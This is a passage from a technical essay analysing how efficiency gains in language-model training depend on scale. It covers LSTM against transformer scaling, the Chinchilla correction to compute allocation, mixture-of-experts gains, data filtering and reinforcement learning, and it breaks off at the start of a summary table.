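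Neither result contradicts a growing gain very strongly. Both studies concern how error falls with more data, and two architectures can share a data exponent and still differ in how they scale with compute. Suppose the loss consists of an irreducible part, an error that falls with model size as N^(−α), and an error that falls with data as D^(−β). If each budget is split optimally between the two, the compute exponent is

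αβ / (α + β)

A well-known fit for transformers by Hoffmann and colleagues has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a compute exponent of 0.154. An architecture with the same β and half the α would have a compute exponent of 0.106. Hestness and colleagues found that their two recurrent networks did differ in how performance scaled with model size, but their comparison included no transformer, so it can't show the effect of direct access to earlier text.

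Liu and Gore (2026) pose a stronger theoretical challenge in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that general mechanisms fix the scaling exponents of current language models, and that architecture and data change only the constants in front. These mechanisms include the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the interference that arises because models store more features than they have dimensions, and the averaging by which successive transformer layers reduce error. On this view, most improvements would be scale-invariant.

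The two transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment have nearly equal exponents, which fits this view. But Liu and Gore test it on three families of transformers, and their third mechanism is specific to transformer layers. They also allow that other classes of model may have different exponents, and LSTMs could belong to such a class.

Liu and Gore's theory predicts a compute exponent of one sixth (about 0.167) for large, well-trained transformers, almost twice the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small ones. If the theory is right, the transformer's line gets steeper beyond the tested range. It is unknown whether the LSTM's line would too, so the true gain at 10²² FLOP could be larger or smaller than the extrapolated 340.

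### A recurrent network that keeps up

The most direct evidence that recurrent networks are not generally weaker than transformers comes from xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. Because the runs extend past 10²² FLOP, the comparison at modern scale is measured rather than extrapolated.

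The result calls for some caution because passage length affects which architecture wins. Beck and colleagues mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens and counted all the operations that transformers use to compare tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these comparisons increase the transformer's other computation by a fraction of about n / (12d), where n is the passage length in tokens and d is the model's width. The increase is about 4% for 128 tokens and a width of 256, as in Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer, and about 67% for 8,192 tokens and a width of 1,024.

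Beck and colleagues attribute the xLSTM's advantage largely to this difference. Compute-optimal xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters have about the same loss, but the xLSTM uses less compute to combine tokens, so a given amount of compute can train a larger model. Three of the five authors work at NXAI, a company that publishes the xLSTM code, and it would be useful for a group with no stake in the result to repeat the comparison.

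The xLSTM differs from the older LSTM in more than its memory. The version in the study can process a passage's tokens in parallel during training, and it alternates its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers like those in transformers. Its results show that a recurrent network can match transformers over a wide range of compute, but not that the LSTM of 2017 could have done so. The growing gain that Gundlach and colleagues report is an advantage over the recurrent networks available at the time, and another invention might have provided much of it.

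### Did the LSTM get a fair trial?

The main doubt about the language experiment is whether better-trained LSTMs would have had a steeper line. A poor training choice could make the transformer's gain seem to grow when it doesn't, but only if it hurt large LSTMs more than small ones. If it hurt them all equally, it would raise the whole line without changing its slope.

The most worrying choice is the length of the LSTM's training window. An LSTM learns by tracing each error back through the steps that led to it, and Gundlach and colleagues stopped the tracing after 32 steps. The LSTM could still carry information forward from earlier steps, but it wasn't directly trained to do so, while the transformer learned from all 128 tokens. If long-range context becomes more valuable as models improve, this handicap would grow with compute and flatten the LSTM's line.

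Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings, including the short window, from a 2017 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. The window therefore reflects the practice of the time and arguably belongs in a historical comparison, but it is less suitable for judging what the architecture could do. Gundlach and colleagues checked the LSTM's number of layers and dropout, but did not try a longer window. The short window is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs trained with the same context length as their transformers and still fell behind on later tokens.

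Using sequences of only 128 tokens for both architectures is a smaller problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) used two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time to reproduce several essential results about language models, so 128 tokens are evidently enough for regular scaling to appear. Short sequences may even understate the transformer's advantage, because they leave out the distant context that LSTMs handle worst.

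The LSTM has only one layer, while a transformer of width 256 in this experiment has 16. But Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than the single-layer ones at every scale tested and had a smaller exponent.

That may not hold for much larger models. Droppo and Elibol's preliminary tests favoured about one layer per 256 units of width. The widest LSTM in the language experiment had 384 units, so one layer is reasonable there, but a much wider LSTM would have many layers under the same rule. If deeper LSTMs overtake single-layer ones at some scale, the best LSTM at 10²² FLOP would be better than the extrapolated line implies, and the gain would be smaller.

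Another reason for caution is that most of the parameters in these small LSTMs are in the table that stores a vector for each of the 50,257 possible tokens. In the largest one, the table has about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer has only 1.2 million. A single recurrent layer would have more parameters than the table only above a width of about 6,300, which corresponds to roughly 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 tokens per parameter. Much of the extrapolation to 10²² FLOP therefore uses models dominated by the token table to predict the behaviour of models dominated by recurrent layers. Kaplan and colleagues found a much cleaner trend for transformers when they left such tables out of the parameter count.

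Finally, researchers know much more about training transformers at scale. A check by Gundlach and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. The 2017 training recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising its data. Removing dropout from an LSTM of width 64 lowered its best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the LSTM's fitted exponent, achieving the same improvement with compute alone would take about eight times as much, which is roughly the transformer's entire advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues corrected this problem, but other inherited settings could also be making the LSTM perform worse.

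Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that extensive tuning at every scale might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that the field needed years to work out how to scale transformers. Their transformer result can be checked against that of Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and slightly different data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale.

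The transformer's gain over the LSTM would stop growing with compute if the LSTM's exponent were 0.093 instead of 0.067. An error that large seems unlikely, because the speech study also found a steeper line for transformers. But an exponent of 0.079 would reduce the growth to the rate found in speech, and an error of that size can't be ruled out given the small range tested and the limited tuning.

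## What was gained by correcting the balance between model size and training data?

The comparison of LSTMs and transformers assumed that each run divided its compute sensibly between model size and training data. Until 2022, the developers of the largest language models mostly did not divide it that way. Gundlach and colleagues treat the correction as a second scale-dependent advance, after the transformer. Developers needed no new architecture and only had to train smaller networks on more text with the same compute.

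### Two rules for splitting a budget

Because training compute is roughly C = 6ND, with N parameters and D training tokens, doubling the model at a fixed budget halves the text it can train on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe the trade-off with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives the condition for the best split:

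αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The best model size N therefore grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size N should grow with compute C as C^0.73, and training data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent for N in three ways. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should both grow about threefold when compute grows tenfold. This became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

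If compute grows a millionfold, Kaplan and colleagues' rule makes the model 24,000 times larger and the dataset 42 times larger, while the equal-growth rule makes both 1,000 times larger.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

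Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large text collection.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in other ways too. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, AdamW, which also improved results in Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller tests. Its developers kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, changed the tokenizer slightly and adjusted the mix of data. By the 6ND approximation, its training run used about 17% more compute than Gopher's. It also trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test material, a risk that Hoffmann and colleagues raise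 for the text-prediction results. The better balance between model size and data therefore probably accounts for most, but not all, of the improvement.

Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, better controlled test at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained one model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and another with 4.74 billion, close to their reading of the older rule. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

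### Where the earlier rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so a run judged partway through looked worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have.

This was a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older procedure and then corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs in all. Their exponents for N on one of two datasets were as follows.

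| Procedure | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting by model size, without decay | 0.50 |

(The comparable exponent in the 2020 paper is 0.88. The familiar 0.73 comes from a later adjustment for batch size.)

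The last layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates a large model's compute by about 10% and a very small model's by about 90%. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of training, a period called warmup. They used the same warmup for every model, although the smallest models should have finished training before it ended. These models therefore needed far more text than they would have with a suitable warmup. Because small runs already seemed to need a lot of data, the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with compute, and it seemed best to use most of any added compute on larger models.

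Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give more weight to how the parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table of token vectors that makes up much of a small model. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was true, simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, and left the embeddings out of the count. They obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

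The two papers disagree about how much each cause contributed, partly because Porian and colleagues start from the raw exponent, while Pearce and Song start from the adjusted one. But they agree that learning-rate decay was not the main cause, and that model size and training data should grow roughly equally. The causes they identify all distort results for small models most. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and many were much smaller, so the error was already in the trend that developers later extrapolated to models a hundred times larger.

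Hoffmann and colleagues' paper also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from the colours and positions in a published graph and refitted the loss formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted one implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with how they trained Chinchilla. The replication therefore supports the rule of thumb but undermines the published constants, which Gundlach and colleagues used to calculate the gain.

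### The gain at different budgets

Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from formulas, without new training runs. They start with a budget C and split it by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which in FLOP is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They put these values into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to get the loss that such a run would reach. Then they calculate how much compute an optimally split run needs for the same loss, which is 5.4 × 10¹⁹ divided by the reducible loss to the power 6.5. The gain, M(C), is the first budget divided by the second:

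M(C) = C × (28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.0756)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10¹⁹)

The expression in brackets is the reducible loss of the badly split run. Its first part comes from limited model size and its second from limited data.

The table gives M(C) with the published constants and with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. The optimal sizes also use the refitted constants.

| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' rule | Optimal parameters | M(C), published constants | M(C), refitted constants |
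|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 7.6 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 80 million | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 850 million | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 500 billion | 52 billion | 11 | 5.4 |

The gain shrinks at first because the older rule starts with models that are too small and enlarges them too fast as compute grows. With the published constants, the two rules recommend the same model, with about 180 million parameters, at around 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so M is 1 at that budget. Above it, the older rule's models are too large and are trained on too little text, and the mismatch grows with compute.

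The local exponent of M(C) changes with compute because the badly split run's reducible loss is the sum of two power laws with different exponents. Changing the exponent of the loss curve would instead produce a gain that follows a single power of C, like the transformer's gain over the LSTM. With the published constants, M's local exponent is −0.29 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 0.13 at 10²⁰ and 0.38 at 3 × 10²³, and it approaches 0.51 as the data term comes to dominate. Gundlach and colleagues offer a simple power law with exponent 0.51 as an approximation from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but this is too early. At 3 × 10²³ it gives a gain of about 5, less than half the value from their full formula.

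The gain at the small end is probably not real. N excludes embedding parameters in the older rule but includes them in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the derivation of M(C) treats the two as the same. A model with 1.7 million non-embedding parameters has about 7.4 million in total by Pearce and Song's conversion. Recalculating with that size, and with the extra compute it implies, reduces the gain in the first row from 2.1 to about 1.2. The correction hardly affects the large models, because embeddings are a small share of their parameters.

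At large compute budgets, M(C) depends heavily on how one reads the older rule. For 10²¹ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues get a model of 7.7 billion parameters from the rule, while Hoffmann and colleagues get 4.68 billion. If the rule's models are smaller by that proportion at every budget, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7 to 2.2 with the published constants, and from 2.4 to 1.5 with the refitted ones. The 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues multiply into their estimate of total progress is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

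### What developers had actually been doing

M(C) measures the gain over a developer who followed the older rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which recipe the developers used. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later ones. But Kaplan and colleagues remarked that, because of hardware constraints, researchers typically trained models that were smaller than the most efficient size, and trained them for longer.

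The sizes of the best-known models suggest that developers were influenced by the older rule but did not follow it exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues list several large models of the time that were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, despite large differences in size. The table compares three of them with what the older rule would have recommended for the same compute. The gains are calculated from the refitted formula. MT-NLG is a model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

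| Model | Actual parameters and tokens | Under the older rule | Gain over the actual split | Gain over the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 510 billion, 100 billion | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 720 billion, 115 billion | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 1,070 billion, 130 billion | 2.9 | 7.4 |

All three models had a third to a half of the parameters the rule recommends, and two to three times the data. Rebalancing them would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, well below what M(C) gives at their budgets. The published constants give larger gains over the actual splits, by factors of 3.0 to 6.3, but they also imply an optimum of well over 20 tokens per parameter, which the other evidence doesn't support.

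The imbalance got worse as models grew from GPT-3 to MT-NLG, because developers put nearly all their additional compute into size. Correcting it would have yielded a gain of less than a factor of 2 in 2020, and about a factor of 3 for the largest of these models two years later. The gain therefore does grow with scale, but more slowly than M(C) implies.

Developers also didn't settle at the new optimum after 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to use. By the refitted formula, a run with Gopher's budget and 200 tokens per parameter uses 1.6 times as much compute as a balanced run would need to reach the same loss. GPT-3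 was about as inefficient, because it was trained on too few tokens per parameter. A study that counts only training compute would therefore find no progress in allocation between GPT-3 and such a model, although the newer model is far cheaper to run.

### Whether a corrected mistake is an advance

By the usual definition, the correction is algorithmic progress, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include the split between data and parameters in their definition of an algorithm. The correction was also new knowledge, since several of the most capable laboratories had been training oversized models at great expense. Finding the error took hundreds of training runs.

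The objection is that the gain exists only relative to a mistake. A developer who had always used about 20 tokens per parameter, instead of following the older rule, would have gained nothing in 2022. The transformer is different, since no choice of settings would have turned a 2017 LSTM into one. The correction became valuable as compute grew, because the older rule's error did more harm at larger budgets. If budgets had stayed around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older rule would have been nearly as good as the new one.

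This matters most for extrapolation. The gain over the older rule keeps rising with compute, but only because a recipe that developers have abandoned falls further behind the balanced one. If developers had instead kept training on 300 billion tokens and spent all additional compute on larger models, the refitted formula implies that their reducible loss could never have fallen below 0.13. A balanced run reaches that level at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beyond that budget, the gain over the fixed-data recipe is undefined because no model trained that way could match the balanced run.

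No developer would have followed such a recipe for long, because they would have seen larger models stop improving. A more reasonable measure of the correction's benefit is the compute it saved on the models developers were actually building, which was roughly a factor of 2 to 3 for the largest ones in 2021 and 2022. Later increases in compute preserve that saving, but add to it only if developers would otherwise have kept making the same mistake.

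## Which other advances depend on scale, and which do not?

Gundlach and colleagues count only the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data as scale-dependent, and treat every other advance in their total as a constant multiplier. Their experiments support this fairly well for small refinements of the transformer. They relied on other people's estimates for mixture of experts, and later studies suggest that its gains do depend on scale.

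### Refinements of the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time. Each run trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They tuned the learning rate for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
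|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit responds to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization placement | Keeps internal values in a stable range | After each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Normalization type | Same | LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into parameter updates | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
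| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the updates during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Some of these numbers depend on the setup. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.7 from rotary encoding, while an earlier report found only 1.1 to 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to vary with the length of the training passages.

The older transformer from the LSTM comparison reverts the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule together, so comparing it with the modern transformer shows whether the combined gain from these changes grows with compute. The older version's scaling exponent is 0.089 and the modern version's is 0.093. With those exponents, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply the modern version's gain by only about 1.8, compared with about 48 for the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Training the modern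 transformer with SGD at several scales gave nearly the same slope as training it with AdamW, although the SGD runs were less stable.

So these refinements look close to scale-invariant, at least in models of up to 29 million parameters. But Gundlach and colleagues didn't scale the four reverted components separately, so a growing gain from one could have offset a shrinking gain from another. Measuring in FLOP also doesn't fully capture some benefits, such as the more stable training that comes from placing normalization before each layer. If a large model fails to train without this placement, no compute-equivalent gain describes the difference.

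### Why the gains do not simply multiply

If the four reverted components acted independently, their separate gains would multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues report a combined gain of only 1.33.

They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing only the engine would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, Adam helps transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

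An ablation measures what a component adds when all the others are in place. If components support one another, the product of their measured gains exceeds the gain from the whole package. Suppose two changes triple efficiency when used together but do nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole factor of 3, so multiplying the two ablation results would give 9 instead of 3.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the figure of 1.33 suggests. The separate gains come from individual training curves, while 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling laws. A footnote gives the combined gain from individual training curves as 2.7, which is the fairer comparison with 3.55. The fitted lines are also unreliable at this loss, because the transformers reach it at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the fits use only points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. With the exponents rounded as published, the two lines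 show no gain there.

Gundlach and colleagues give a second example, in which all the changes since the LSTM had a predicted combined gain of 21.7 but an actual gain of 7.9. This example adds little, because its prediction includes the same 3.55 and the actual gain falls short by the same factor. The gains probably overlap, but the loss from overlap may be closer to a quarter than to the roughly 60% the headline figures imply.

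### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of those parameters are in the feed-forward layers. A mixture of experts replaces each of these layers with many networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few experts. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more computation per token.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design because it is hard to train at small scale. They estimated from several published comparisons that its gain was no more than 2, and they treated it as constant. The August 2026 essay from Forethought disputes both the estimate and the assumption that the gain is constant. It cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

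The lower of these figures comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and measured the compute-equivalent gain of mixtures of experts over dense models. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and amount of data change with compute, so that neither design was held back by poor settings. The gain grew with compute, and it was larger when the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token.

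For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, the paper's fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.5 at 10²⁰ and 7.2 at 10²². These values assume the logarithm bases that reproduce the paper's results. The gain rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it grows roughly as C^0.10. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster, as C^0.28.

The experiments behind the formula went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To check the prediction at 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The other was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters that used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture of experts had a slightly higher average score on benchmarks, 45.5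 against 44.0, though it did much worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

This is good evidence for a gain of about 7 at that scale, but one pair of models can't confirm that the gain grows. Both models also trained on roughly three to four times the compute-optimal amount of data, according to the study's own allocation formulas, so the test doesn't compare the best possible run of each kind.

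The higher figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). They gave the experts 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward layer and varied how finely they divided the experts. They then fitted separate loss formulas to dense models and mixtures of experts, and compared the compute-optimal run of each. The formulas imply a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10²⁵.

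The comparison is sound in principle, but it relies on extrapolation. The mixtures of experts had at most 3.7 billion parameters and used fewer than 100 million of them per token. By the usual approximation, the largest run used no more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so even the figure for 10²⁰ FLOP is slightly outside the range of the data.

The figure for 10²⁵ is doubtful. The fits put the irreducible loss at 0.47, and the paper predicts a loss of 1.37 for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other groups' estimates of the irreducible loss of web text start at about 1.7, so this model would do better than those groups think any model could. Differences in text and tokenizer could account for some of the gap, but it is large. The published coefficients and predicted losses also give a gain of only about 28 at that budget. Rounding may explain the difference, since a 1% change in the dense model's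 reducible loss changes the compute it needs by about 17%.

Tian and colleagues suggest two reasons why their gains are smaller. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, which may have disadvantaged some of them, and their design used a smaller share of its experts for each token. Tian and colleagues' tuned comparison is more trustworthy, so a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP is better supported than one of 20 or more.

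Clark and colleagues (2022) had concluded the opposite, that the advantage of mixtures of experts shrinks with model size and that very large dense models would outperform them. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found that mixtures of experts need longer training to do well, so keeping the data fixed puts them at a growing disadvantage as models get larger. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the amount of data separately for each design and budget, the advantage grew with scale. Whether an advance gains or loses value with scale can therefore depend on what else the experimenter scales.

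The estimate of 2 may still be reasonable for the mixture-of-experts models developers built up to 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' accounting ends. They acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale. The larger model in Ant Group's test pair has 384 small experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, whereas early designs had far fewer divisions and usually made each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that adding experts sometimes mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent. But both experimental studies that gave each design a suitable amount of data found that the gain grew with scale, so mixture of experts probably belongs with the scale-dependent advances.

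These gains are measured only in arithmetic operations. The larger model in the test pair has almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model, and Krajewski and colleagues found that very fine division can add more routing time than it saves.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Image recognition shows why the choice of reference algorithm needs care. Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, dominated the field for almost a decade after AlexNet. Vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, then increasingly replaced them. Many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks do well on small or moderate datasets but can't compete on very large ones. If so, the transformer's advantage in vision would depend on scale, as it seems to in language.

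In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind found little evidence for that belief. Many of the papers behind it had compared transformers with ResNet, a convolutional design from several years earlier. The team trained NFNets, a more recent convolutional family, on about 4 billion labelled images, then trained them further on ImageNet. The table compares their largest model with published vision transformers. Hours are for one core of a TPU-v4, a Google chip, and the transformers' hours are estimates.

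| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Core hours before the ImageNet stage |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Chip-hours are a less neutral measure than FLOP. Smith and colleagues note that their networks run better on the TPU-v4 than on other chips. On the older TPU-v3, the NFNet would take about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints 250, evidently meaning thousands), slightly more than ViT-g/14 and SoViT needed. Smith and colleagues trained only the convolutional networks and took the transformers' accuracy from other papers. Their results show that the two designs perform about equally well at large budgets, but not how the gap changes with compute.

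*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) had already narrowed the gap by gradually bringing the design of a standard ResNet closer to that of a vision transformer, while still using only convolutional components. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and scalability.

Vision transformers may therefore have a growing advantage over the original ResNet but almost none over the best convolutional networks. Similarly, the transformer's growing lead over the old LSTM may not extend to the xLSTM.

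### Data filtering

Some advances may lose value as compute grows. Developers usually filter web text before training, which helps a great deal at ordinary compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain in efficiency for one heavily filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, from a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the effects of filtering when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the DCLM-Baseline filter kept 2.1%, about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured loss on three separate collections of cleaner text.

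The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best when a model of about 330 million parameters or more was trained for long enough. At 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever overtaking the four looser filters.

This seems to have two causes. A filtered dataset is small, so a long run must repeat it many times, and each repetition teaches the model less. Large models also tolerate bad text surprisingly well. When Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words had been shuffled, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them. They suggest that a large enough model can handle good and bad text separately, while in a small model the two interfere.

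The value of a filter depends on how much compute is available relative to the supply of text. With larger samples, models needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. For a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text became better than text from a standard filter called RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens.

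For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on the unfiltered text would start to outperform training on filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. Two projection methods agree, but both extrapolate from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. The experiments also used only dense transformers and included no later training stages. The reversal is well supported at small scale, but the point at which it would occur at full scale is very uncertain. Below that point, Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck.

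### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since about 2024, developers have added a stage of training in which a model writes out its reasoning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed. According to Forethought's essay, this method probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their study, though they cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Because that estimate is a single multiplier, it can't show whether the gain changes with scale.

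The method's gains probably depend on scale to some extent, because it can reinforce a success only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts, it has a 0.16% chance of producing anything to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, the chance is about 81%. A larger pretrained model should have the higher success rate on more problems. Forethought's essay also mentions several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger, longer-trained ones.

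This argument supports a minimum scale better than it supports a gain that keeps growing. Once a model solves nearly all its practice problems, it again has little to learn from them, so further gains depend on harder problems as well as a larger model. "Scale" could also mean the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the gains from that compute may follow a different curve from the gains from pretraining compute.

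Forethought's essay calls the question "deeply uncertain". Its author knows of no study that measures the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, but would be surprised if the gain from reinforcement learning didn't depend on scale to some extent. Such a study would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, each of which affects the result. The main value of reinforcement learning may also lie in how well the learned skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks, and the author knows of no clear public proposal for measuring that.

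## How much measured progress would have occurred with compute held fixed?

Gundlach and colleagues add up the efficiency gains from advances in language models between 2012 and 2023, and attribute most of the total to the two advances that depend on scale. Their fitted curves also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain would have remained if training runs had stopped growing, though the estimate depends heavily on when the growth stops.

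### Adding up the advances

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the total for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is their trend line's value for a notable run in 2023. Their reference algorithm is an LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
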